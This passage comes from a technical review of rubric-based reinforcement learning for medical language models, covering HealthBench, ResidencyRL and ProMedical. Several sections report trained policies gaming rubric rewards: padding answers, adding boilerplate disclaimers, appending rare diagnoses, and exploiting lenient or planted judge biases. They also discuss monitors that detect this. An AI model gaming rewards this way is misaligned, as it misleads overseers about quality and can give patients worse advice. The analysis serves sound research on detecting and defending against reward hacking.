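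The reasoning results also differ from the description by Lyu and colleagues, who write that rubric training changed reasoning little and mainly improved helpfulness and safety. That is accurate for the draft rubrics, which left the reasoning score at 39.2, but the edited rubrics raised it to 46.1 and the rubrics from principles to 42.2. A larger set of principle rubrics raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 54.9 to 59.8. These gains are modest compared with the others, but reasoning is where the edits helped most on LLMEval-Med.

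The experiment measures only what the physicians' edits add to GPT-5.1's draft rubrics. GPT-5.1 had seen which answer the physicians preferred when it wrote each draft, so a policy trained on the drafts also benefited from the physicians' judgement. Measuring the value of all the physicians' work would require another version of the rubrics, written by GPT-5.1 without seeing any physician's preference.

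Training on rubrics based on principles worked about as well as training on the edited rubrics for the same questions, with scores of 24.4 on HealthBench Hard and 51.1 on the full benchmark. Adding the 16,872 questions whose rubrics no physician had edited raised those scores to 27.2 and 52.9 and brought the safety and ethics score to 87.2. For a team with a limited budget, writing principles is probably a better use of physicians' time than editing thousands of rubrics.

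A separate experiment supports training on a wider variety of questions. Lyu and colleagues kept the amount of computation fixed and trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 different questions, repeating the smaller sets more often. HealthBench Hard scores rose with each increase in the number of questions, most steeply up to 5,000.

Training usually stopped within 20 steps, so it is less clear how many of the questions mattered in the main runs. If each batch contained 64 questions, 20 steps of training would have used at most 1,280 of the 7,034, less than a fifth, and most of the physicians' edits could not have affected the policy. The benefit of the larger set might come from a better mix of questions rather than from their number.

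InfiMed-ORBIT reached almost the same score on HealthBench Hard, 27.5, with the same type of starting model, only 2,082 dialogues and no physician editing. However, its generator used HealthBench's physician-written rubrics as examples. None of the Hard questions were among those examples, but learning the style of the rubrics could still help a policy on the Hard subset.

### Gains outside medicine

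Some of what these policies learn is not medical. Lyu and colleagues also tested theirs on Arena-Hard-v2, a general benchmark of 500 difficult requests. Training on the edited medical rubrics raised the 4-billion-parameter model's creative writing score from 13.2 to 55.3, a gain that criteria about drug doses or emergency care do not explain.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to better attention to what the user wants and better organisation. Those habits would also help patients. But language models also grade this benchmark, so the policy may have learned a style that such judges score highly in any subject. Scores for medical answers graded the same way could rise for the same reason, even if the medical advice did not improve.

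The rubrics can also improve answers without further training. When Lyu and colleagues gave models generated criteria and let them revise their own answers, scores on HealthBench Hard rose, though further revisions soon added little. The models could evidently already meet some of the criteria but had not done so unprompted. Reinforcement learning may likewise work partly by getting models to include what they already know more often.

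Fine-tuning on good answers worked less well than reinforcement learning in their tests. They gave GPT-5.1 the rubrics for 3,000 HealthBench questions, had it write three answers to each question, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the results. Qwen's score on those questions rose from 41.3 to about 52, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no lasting improvement. The comparison with reinforcement learning is not exact, since the later runs used different questions, but it suggests that copying answers written to a rubric doesn't teach the general behaviour behind it.

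### Training on whole consultations

In HealthBench, a model writes the next reply in an existing conversation, but a real consultation also depends on the questions a clinician decides to ask. Baichuan-M2 addresses this with a simulated patient based on medical records and a second model that generates rubrics as the conversation proceeds. Baichuan-M2's rewards apply to fragments of a conversation. Baichuan-M3, its successor, divides the consultation into four stages (questions, possible diagnoses, tests and final diagnosis), gives each its own reward, and requires a certain quality before moving to the next.

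Liévin and colleagues object that neither system learns from a complete consultation. In ResidencyRL, the agent can exchange up to 60 messages with the patient, and it receives a reward only after it submits a diagnosis, an urgency level, a management plan and a clinical note.

One simulated patient is a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips. She takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause such swelling, but mentions only "a blood pressure pill" unless the agent asks for its name. In the published example, the agent asks, identifies the drug as the likely cause, and recommends stopping it and going to an emergency department. An agent that didn't ask could write a fluent, sensible plan for an allergic reaction but leave her on the drug.

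The reward starts with six scores for the consultation, which add up to at most 3 points. Management can earn 1 point and diagnosis 0.67, while history-taking, communication, documentation and style can earn 0.33 each. Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the criteria in separate groups, so that a sympathetic tone is less likely to influence its view of a drug dose. The system then subtracts penalties:

- 3 points for a contraindicated action, such as prescribing opioids to a patient who is hiding an addiction;
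- 2 points for invented clinical information;
- 1 point for other safety violations.

In scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the model also loses 3 points for missing a warning sign or underestimating the urgency, and 2 for missing a critical question. ResidencyRL penalises these serious omissions directly, while ProMedical's veto list largely leaves them out.

The penalties differ in severity, but an unsafe consultation can still score higher than a safe one. An otherwise perfect consultation with an invented fact scores 3 − 2 = 1, while a safe but poor one might score 0.9. The total penalty is also capped at 3 points, so an agent that has recommended a contraindicated drug loses nothing more by missing a warning sign. A consultation with 2.4 points for quality would score 2.4 − 3 = −0.6 with or without the missed warning sign.

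Training used about 57,000 generated scenarios, with adversarial scenarios making up only 2 per cent of the mixture. During the first 100 steps, the median consultation grew from about 18 to 23 turns as the agent learned to ask more questions. History-taking, its weakest skill at the start, improved fastest.

On 200 new adversarial scenarios, consultations with a missed critical question fell from 131 to 87, and those with a missed warning sign fell from 91 to 63. Contraindicated actions fell from 43 to 33, which could be chance, and cases of underestimated urgency rose from 8 to 9. The reward penalised these last two errors by the full 3 points, so the largest penalties didn't always produce the largest improvements. Underestimated urgency was already rare, and GRPO provides little training signal about an error that few answers in a group contain.

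These results come from the same grading system that supplied the reward, so Liévin and colleagues treat them mainly as a check that the agent learned the behaviour it was rewarded for. They also acknowledge that their automatic grader is biased towards the trained model. Even this grader found a missed warning sign in nearly a third of the adversarial consultations.

Results on outside benchmarks were favourable but less certain. On AgentClinic, where the agent must question a simulated patient before diagnosing, accuracy rose from 81.4 to 85.6 per cent for cases based on exam questions and from 53.5 to 60.0 per cent for cases based on hospital records. Neither difference was statistically significant. On CRAFT-MD, another test of diagnosis, the score for free-text diagnoses after a conversation rose from 58.1 to 62.8 per cent, while the score with the full case description and multiple-choice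 answers went from 94.2 to 93.7 per cent. This pattern is consistent with the agent getting better at collecting information without learning much new medicine, although Liévin and colleagues did not find the individual CRAFT-MD gains significant either.

The agent also improved on AMIE Mx, a set of 120 cases with three visits each. Its management reasoning score rose from 80.1 to 88.4 per cent and its communication score from 83.7 to 92.2. The score for diagnosis and management together rose only slightly, from 90.4 to 90.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded this test too, so the gains could partly reflect grader preferences that the agent learned in training.

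### What blinded clinicians preferred

The strongest evidence in *ResidencyRL* comes from board-certified physicians. They read pairs of complete consultations, one by the trained model and one by the original, without knowing which was which. Both models used the same system of prompts and tools, which Google had tuned for the original model, so any advantage for the trained model is less likely to be due to poor instructions for the original.

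The physicians preferred the trained model's consultation in 85 of the 97 pairs and the original model's in 10, with 2 ties. They favoured the trained model's information gathering in 90.7 per cent of pairs, its management plan in 75.3 per cent and its diagnostic assessment in 66.0 per cent.

The physicians expressed a clear preference less often on safety. They judged the trained model's management plan safer in 41 pairs and the original's in 3, and saw no difference in 53. Liévin and colleagues report that the trained model was preferred or tied in 96.9 per cent of cases, but more than half of those cases were ties. The 41 to 3 split is still good evidence of an improvement. The two models' answers did not differ significantly in invented information.

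The comparison was blinded, but the trained model asked more questions, and a physician reading two transcripts can easily see which history is more complete. A more thorough history is usually better, but not always. In one case, a patient had symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. The original model quickly advised emergency care, then invented a medical history for its note. The trained model spent 10 turns asking about risk factors before advising emergency care. Liévin and colleagues say that this did not meaningfully delay the referral. For a real patient typing alone at home, though, it might have been better to give the emergency advice first and take the history afterwards.

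Board-certified oncologists who reviewed the agent's cancer consultations liked its more targeted histories and clearer plans. But they noted that it often asked several questions in one message, which could overwhelm someone who has just learned they may have cancer.

The comparison also includes only the model with and without this training. Physicians judged the trained model's consultations to be better, but this doesn't show that rubrics or safety penalties were necessary. Liévin and colleagues did find that giving the original model examples of good consultations did not match the results of training. Adding a model trained on one overall rating per consultation would have shown more about what the detailed reward contributed.

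Language models played all the patients. The physicians judged 99 of 100 consultations realistic, but that doesn't show that real patients would answer the same questions truthfully or follow the advice.

### Does scoring safety separately help?

None of the results so far isolates the effect of separating safety from proficiency. That would require training two policies from the same starting model on the same questions, criteria and verdicts, changing only how safety is treated. Two of ProMedical's ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a method) come close to this comparison.

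Geng and colleagues tested two alternatives to the veto. When they replaced it with an ordinary weighted penalty, safety fell from 90.26 to 82.65 per cent, and the policy wrote excessively long answers, apparently because these earned enough points to offset its violations. When they trained the GRPO policy on a weighted sum of the three scores, safety was 81.50. Proficiency was slightly higher than with the veto (91.20 against 90.85), but overall accuracy was lower (73.15 against 76.39).

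The safety accuracy of 90.26 per cent in the reward-model ablation is unreliable. In the paper's main results, 90.26 is ProMedical-RM's proficiency accuracy when it compares two answers, while its safety accuracy is 87.39 for pairs and 88.50 for single answers. All four of the ablation's scores for the complete model also appear in the main results, but the ablation labels the 90.26 as safety and the 88.50 as overall pairwise accuracy. A score of 90.26 per cent is also impossible on the benchmark's 230 safety comparisons, because 207 correct would be 90.00 per cent and 208 would be 90.43.

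The comparison between policies has the same problem, because the three scores given for the policy with the veto are identical to the reward model's. The 81.50 for the blended score may be a real measurement, but there is no trustworthy figure to compare it with.

If the true safety figure for the complete reward model is 87.39 or 88.50, its lead over the softer penalty falls from 7.6 points to 4.7 or 5.9. With only 230 comparisons, a difference of that size could be chance. Correcting that figure alone would not make the table consistent with the main results. Two other versions, which kept the safety rule and changed only the treatment of excellence, have safety scores of 89.95 and 90.15. These fit the doubtful 90.26 better than they fit the main results.

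Replacing the veto also should not change how well ProMedical-RM recognises a dangerous drug, because the model scores an answer on one criterion at a time and the veto applies later, when the system combines the scores. It could if the replacement also changed the training labels, or if the figure describes a policy and not the reward model. Geng and colleagues list the experiment under the reward model but discuss the behaviour of a policy.

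The result for the blended reward also depends on its weights. With a large enough weight on safety, it would rank answers much as ProMedical's penalty does, so a poor result for one set of weights doesn't show that every weighted sum would fail.

Other studies offer only indirect evidence. Lyu and colleagues' rubrics give credit for good behaviour and have no separate safety score, yet training on the drafts raised the safety and ethics score by 19.2 points. A policy can therefore improve on a safety test without a veto. However, that test may not measure rare, severe mistakes well, and preventing them is the main reason for having a veto. Xu and colleagues compared different ways of weighting Quark's rewards, none of which included a veto. ResidencyRL has separate penalties, but comparing it with the original model doesn't isolate their effect.

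In the better-controlled comparison from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, requiring the criteria in a group to be met together worked better than using a weighted sum. This supports the general idea that minor merits should not make up for a major failing, but the groups were not safety vetoes.

A convincing test would have physicians count dangerous answers from two policies that differ only in the safety rule. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of severe errors from 10 to 5 per cent, they would need to read about 430 answers from each policy. For a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent, they would need to read about 4,700 from each.

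## How trained models exploit rubric rewards

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without improving its answers. It can learn to write text that the judge wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion, or it can meet the criteria in a way that makes the answer worse, which does not lower the score if no criterion covers the damage.

Suppose a criterion for the man with chest pain reads "advises calling an ambulance and warns him not to drive himself". If the judge overlooks the second half, an answer that mentions only the ambulance gets full credit. A better judge would fix that. But if an answer meets the whole criterion only after 2,000 characters on the causes of chest pain, a judge that applies the rubric correctly still has to give it full credit. Fixing this requires changing the rubric or the formula.

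### Credit for criteria the answer did not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in another. A panel of three more capable models then checked the answers against the same rubrics. On the model's medical answers before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of criteria and the strong judge on 92 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues used the same weak judge in their original experiments.

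Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak judge.

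That share can rise even if the policy gets no better at fooling the judge. If each check finds 10 wrong new credits, caused by random changes in the judge's verdicts, and 15 correct ones, the share is 40 per cent. If real progress then slows and the correct credits drop to 5, the share rises to 67 per cent, although the number of errors has not changed. The scores are better evidence. In the medical run, the weak judge's reward rose until about the end of training, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36.

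The split was similar on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the weak-judge policy lost a quarter of its gain, but the loss is about a fifth by their own scores. That policy still finished about six points above the untrained model.

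The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. They gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, with nearly the same proportion of each kind.

The researchers also devised a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares the probability that the policy gives those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the signal tracked the panel's scores closely and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak, so a team could use it to decide when to stop training. But the signal also depends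 on the rubric, so it cannot reveal harm that no criterion covers.

### Biases planted in the judge

In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows exactly when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) therefore planted known biases. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature: certain words, a fixed format, blessing phrases or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on instruction-following tasks, with one bias per run, and the model exploited it in six of the eight runs.

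| Training on HealthBench | Exploitation begins | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | – | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | step 91 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | step 68 | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | step 460 | 36.1 |

Self-praise did the most damage and appeared last. During the first 60 steps it was more common in poor answers than in good ones, so the ordinary part of the reward probably kept it from spreading at first. Blessing phrases were about equally common in good and poor answers and spread much sooner. A training run that looks healthy after 400 steps can therefore still go badly wrong. The sizes of the losses are less informative, because a bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most biases in a real judge.

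Wang, Hao and colleagues also used the planted biases to test an agent they built to find the training step where a shortcut emerged. The agent reads training logs and compares early answers with late ones. It had access to the rubrics and total scores but not the planted bonus. Its best version missed the reference step by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, while general coding agents given the same logs missed it by 33 to 70.

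A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at one checkpoint at a time, raised no alarm in three runs, the HealthBench ones. Wishing a patient well looks normal in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in nearly every answer. The comparison covered only runs with exploitation, so it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Full marks for a worse answer

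Better judging did not remove the second failure. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of models compare the untrained model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the policy trained under the strong judge. The panel chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions when it had the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent when it did not. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

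| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions to the panel may have exaggerated this reversal. They made conciseness one of the five qualities and told the models to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That rule is sensible for medicine, but it penalizes the trained policy's particular weaknesses. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to those instructions. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims grew too. The error rate had almost no relation to how much of the rubric an answer met. Longer answers therefore probably contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, but a patient could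 still act on any of those errors.

The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout. Absence criteria require it to avoid faults such as false statements or invented details. In the training rubrics, presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. A model can add these to any answer without any medical knowledge.

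A rubric that mixes presence and absence criteria can favour longer answers. Suppose it has ten criteria of equal weight, nine for presence and one that reads "contains no medically incorrect statements". If an extra paragraph has a 30 per cent chance of meeting another presence criterion and a 20 per cent chance of introducing an error, it changes the expected score by 0.03 − 0.02 = +0.01. After the first error, the answer has already failed the absence criterion, so the next paragraph can raise the expected score by 0.03 however many errors it adds.

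HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1 per cent of the weight on presence and 22.5 per cent on absence. On its questions, the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and its safety rating barely changed. Mahmoud and colleagues consider these small changes consistent with the better balance. But the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the panel gave these ratings without seeing them. A simpler explanation is that answers to these questions lengthened less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

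Lists of diagnoses create the same incentive. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that appended rare diseases to every case to earn credit, and others that gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases.

### Higher scores and protocol-level rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. The medical policy that lost more than half its score on the physician-consensus criteria also raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, from 26.6 to 32.1. Judged by the question-specific score alone, the policy would have seemed to improve. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which is that an emergency referral should not be lost in verbose text.

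The incentive to exploit the rubric existed before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them on a 100-point scale. Naming one more rubric item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all. An answer could therefore omit its most important recommendation, name one more rubric item and still score higher.

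Scores on the consensus criteria fell under all three graders, but the size of the drop varied. With a grader from the training judge's own family, the score fell from 78.0 to 69.8, a much smaller drop than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With GPT-5.6-luna, it fell from 33.7 to 14.4.

The proposed remedy is a protocol-level rubric, which is still specific to one question but scores criteria in groups. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of care, rewrites each group as a paragraph, and adds a failure clause naming something that voids the group's credit. The judge then gives one verdict per group. In one example, about a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria worth 233 points become four groups.

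| Group | Points | An answer fails if, for example, it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent, or omits advice about not eating or drinking |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless causes, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected examinations | 36 | leaves out CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

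Minor merits can no longer make up for a failure in the same group, but those in other groups still can. An answer that treats the accident as non-urgent but passes the other three groups scores 174/233, or 0.75, while one that only sends the user to hospital with the right precautions scores 0.25. The rule also penalizes every failure within a group equally, so forgetting the advice about food and drink loses the same 59 points as telling the user to stay at home.

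Training on these protocol-level rubrics gave a score of 36.8 on the consensus criteria, 10.8 points more than training on the weighted sum, and raised the question-specific score to 35.0. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 on the consensus criteria with these rubrics and 29.5 with the weighted sum, but it had scored 62.5 before training. Much of the benefit seems to come from dropping the weighted sum, because training on a single rating for the original list did about as well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the groups and graded the results. With GPT-5.6-luna as the grader, the protocol-level rubrics scored 20.3, slightly below the 21.6 for the single rating. Rewriting the rubrics had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler alternatives.

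Grouping also has drawbacks. On research questions that call for broad coverage, the protocol-level policy scored 61.1, below the weighted-sum policy's 62.9. Merging everything into one group gave every answer the same reward in about two thirds of GRPO's answer groups, so those groups provided no training signal.

### How well the defences work

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested several defences on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The general criterion in the table is that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user.

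| Training | Consensus criteria | Question-specific criteria | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| … with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| … with triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| … with the general criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| … with a strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
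| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| … with the general criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
| … with a moderate KL penalty (0.01) | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Length control made the answers 42 per cent shorter but barely more appropriate, since a shorter answer can still address the easy criteria and omit the main decision. The strong KL penalty worked mostly by preventing the policy from learning. Protocol-level rubrics with a moderate penalty look like the best compromise in the table for a team that cares most about the main decision, but after training they too score below the untrained model.

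The researchers got better results from plain fine-tuning, in which they trained the same model to imitate ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria and matched the protocol-level policy on HealthBench overall, although its accuracy on MedQA exam questions fell by 5.7 points. A model has far less opportunity to exploit a rubric used once, to select answers, than one used as a reward over hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning, so the result may depend on the quality and variety of the training answers.

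**Stronger judges** help with the first failure and somewhat with the second. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points. Using several judges could help further if their errors were independent. Three judges that each wrongly credit 10 per cent of unmet criteria would then unanimously credit only 0.1 per cent of them. But the weak and strong judges failed on the same kinds of criteria, and requiring a unanimous vote doesn't prevent an error when the same ambiguous phrase misleads all three judges.

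**Giving more weight to absence criteria**, which check that an answer leaves out something unwanted, addresses the incentive to add text. But these criteria are harder to write because an answer can go wrong in so many ways. A team can penalise exploits it has already seen. The diagnostic-reasoning project does this by penalising diagnoses that contradict the patient's details, or that also match most of a list of similar but wrong diseases.

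Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, avoid the need to foresee each fault. Their reward, FORK, combines recall, the weighted share of the rubric that an answer covers, with precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. With equal weight on each,

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A reward that combines recall and precision gives 0.53 to a long answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.4, and 0.70 to a shorter one with 0.7 for both. On HealthBench, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this reward beat its untrained version in 74.1 per cent of comparisons, while one trained with the ordinary coverage reward did so in 22.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favour concise answers, so part of the gain may have come from how closely the reward matches the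 test.

Precision is a weak safeguard against a rare, dangerous sentence. An answer with a recall of 0.8 and 20 sentences, all necessary and correct, scores 0.89. If a recommendation of atropine for the glaucoma patient replaces a sentence that earns no rubric credit, precision falls to 0.95 and the score to 0.87.

**Changing the rubric during training** makes a shortcut less reliable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random part of each rubric at every step. In their medical run with Qwen3-8B without dropout, a stronger judge's score on HealthBench Hard peaked at 31.2 near step 240 and averaged 28.2 between steps 400 and 600. Dropping about half the criteria raised that later average to 30.1. Stopping at the peak would have given a slightly higher score than either average, provided that the team could run the stronger judge from time to time.

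Dropout changes which criteria count but adds none. Other methods add new criteria as the policy's answers change, which could catch new faults. Ryu and colleagues tested one such method and report that training with it reduced compliance with absence criteria, as training with the ordinary reward did. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, and a team could combine it with any of these defences.

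### What a safety veto cannot catch

A veto stops the policy from offsetting a listed, detected violation with extra detail. It also removes one reason for padding, which is consistent with Geng and colleagues' report that answers became overlong when they softened their veto. The failure clause is the closest these experiments come to testing such a rule. Before training, the protocol-level reward deducted 5.8 points for an unnecessary high-risk test that the weighted sum did not penalize. After training, policies with failure clauses scored 36.8 on the consensus criteria and those without them scored 34.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

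The veto relies on a judge or reward model, so it shares the first failure. Suppose a policy makes 100 violations, and the judge detects 87 but always misses the other 13. If training removes 90 per cent of the detectable violations, the judge's count falls by 90 per cent. But about 22 violations remain, and more than half are of the kind the judge misses. If those also raise the judge's scores, as invented credentials might, training could increase them. Measuring them requires checking a sample with a different judge or with physicians.

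A veto also does not prevent the second failure when the answer contains nothing forbidden. In one case from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. The advice is right and the answer contains no dangerous statement, so it would pass a check for prohibited content. An answer that includes a correct warning among twenty irrelevant ones would also pass. Vetoing answers that lack a disclaimer could make this worse, since the policy can avoid the veto by adding boilerplate to every answer.

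Rubric writers could veto any answer that puts something else before the emergency advice. Like a veto on omissions, this rule would have to be written for each case, and someone would have to foresee the case before training begins.

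## What the benchmarks can and cannot show about safe care

Most evidence for training on rubrics consists of scores that one language model gave to another's answers. Whether a higher score means safer care depends on how accurate the grader is, where the test's criteria come from and which patients its questions describe.

### How well graders agree with physicians

HealthBench's usual grader is GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians used to check such graders. For each verdict, a physician judged whether one answer met one criterion, and in most cases two physicians judged the same answer and criterion. The physicians marked 77 per cent of criteria as met and disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

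Because physicians marked most criteria as met, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77 per cent of the time without ever noticing a fault. HealthBench therefore uses a measure called macro F1. It starts with a separate score for each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met":

F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + false alarms + misses).

For "not met", a match is a criterion that both the grader and the physician marked "not met". A false alarm is one that only the grader marked "not met", and a miss is one that only the physician did. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The grader that always answers "met" gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

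GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Its macro F1 against physicians is 0.709, while physicians' agreement with one another ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples and found 0.707 for GPT-4.1 with physicians and 0.681 for physicians with one another.

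However, that is a low standard. If two physicians each pass 77 per cent of criteria and disagree on 22 per cent, only 12 per cent fail with both, so when one marks a criterion as not met, the other agrees only about half the time. Emergency referrals were among the most disputed topics, with 25.8 per cent disagreement. Physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked information (28.0 per cent) as when nothing was uncertain (13.2 per cent). Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4 per cent).

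Graders with similar overall agreement with physicians can also make very different errors. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, compared five graders with physicians while developing an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The table covers criteria on which the physicians agreed. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last is calculated from them.

| Grader | Overall agreement | Met criteria recognised | Unmet criteria recognised | Macro F1 |
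|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2 | 100 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7 | 96.3 | 44.6 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4 | 92.9 | 55.3 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1 | 80.7 | 69.5 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 81.9 | 0.64 |

Llama-4 Maverick has a higher macro F1 than GPT-5 but misses more than half of the unmet criteria, whereas GPT-5 misses fewer than one in five. GPT-5 would be the better choice for finding missing emergency advice, even though it also marks as unmet 30 per cent of the criteria that physicians judged to be met. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, misses about a third of the criteria that physicians agreed were unmet.

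The choice of grader also affects how high the scores are. GPT-5 marked criteria as met almost 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, so two papers that use different graders could report very different scores for the same answers.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, gives a less favourable comparison. On 52 English cases, agreement between its graders and physicians reached a macro F1 of about 0.67, compared with 0.73 among physicians. In its Japanese cases, two physicians' total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, where a perfect score is 1. Averaging over thousands of answers largely removes random differences of that size, but not a single grader's consistent bias.

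*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a language-model judge's ratings against physicians' ratings separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison of five such judges in which even the best judge matched clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria.

### ProMedical's agreement figures

ProMedical's figures look much better, with GPT-4.1's labels matching those of human experts 93.2 per cent of the time. But simple percentage agreement can hide failures on rare verdicts. If 3 per cent of the labels concerned safety violations, a judge could miss all of them and still agree with the experts 97 per cent of the time.

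ProMedical's physicians reached a weighted kappa of 0.88 with one another. In its unweighted form, kappa (agreement beyond chance) is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on 75.6 per cent of 911 items. Their kappa was 0.512, which implies chance agreement of 50 per cent, since (0.756 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.512. If both had marked 77 per cent of the items as met, chance agreement would have been about 65 per cent, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.31.

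The same formula gives a kappa of roughly 0.38 for HealthBench's physicians. Besides the weighting, the criteria probably explain part of the gap between 0.38 and 0.88. The HealthBench check used 34 general criteria, while ProMedical's physicians had a detailed rubric for each question.

Neither figure shows whether GPT-4.1 tends to be too lenient or too strict on safety, and the contradictory error analysis by Geng and colleagues does not settle the question.

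### Circular testing

InfiMed-ORBIT and Health-SCORE both derive their training criteria from HealthBench. A model trained on such criteria can do well on HealthBench, even on questions held back for testing, because it has learned what that benchmark's physicians usually reward, such as a certain kind of follow-up question or warning. Those habits may well be good, but HealthBench scores can't show whether other physicians would value them as much.

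An evaluation is also circular when the same model, or a closely related one, labels the training data and grades the test. GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs that trained ProMedical's reward model, and it is also HealthBench's usual grader.

Suppose a criterion requires an answer to name the symptoms that should send a patient to hospital, but GPT-4.1 also gives credit for "seek help if you get worse". Before training, 30 per cent of answers name the symptoms and the rest say nothing about when to seek help. After training, the same 30 per cent name them and another 40 per cent contain the vague phrase. The pass rate under GPT-4.1's grading would rise from 30 to 70 per cent, although no more answers would tell patients which symptoms to watch for.

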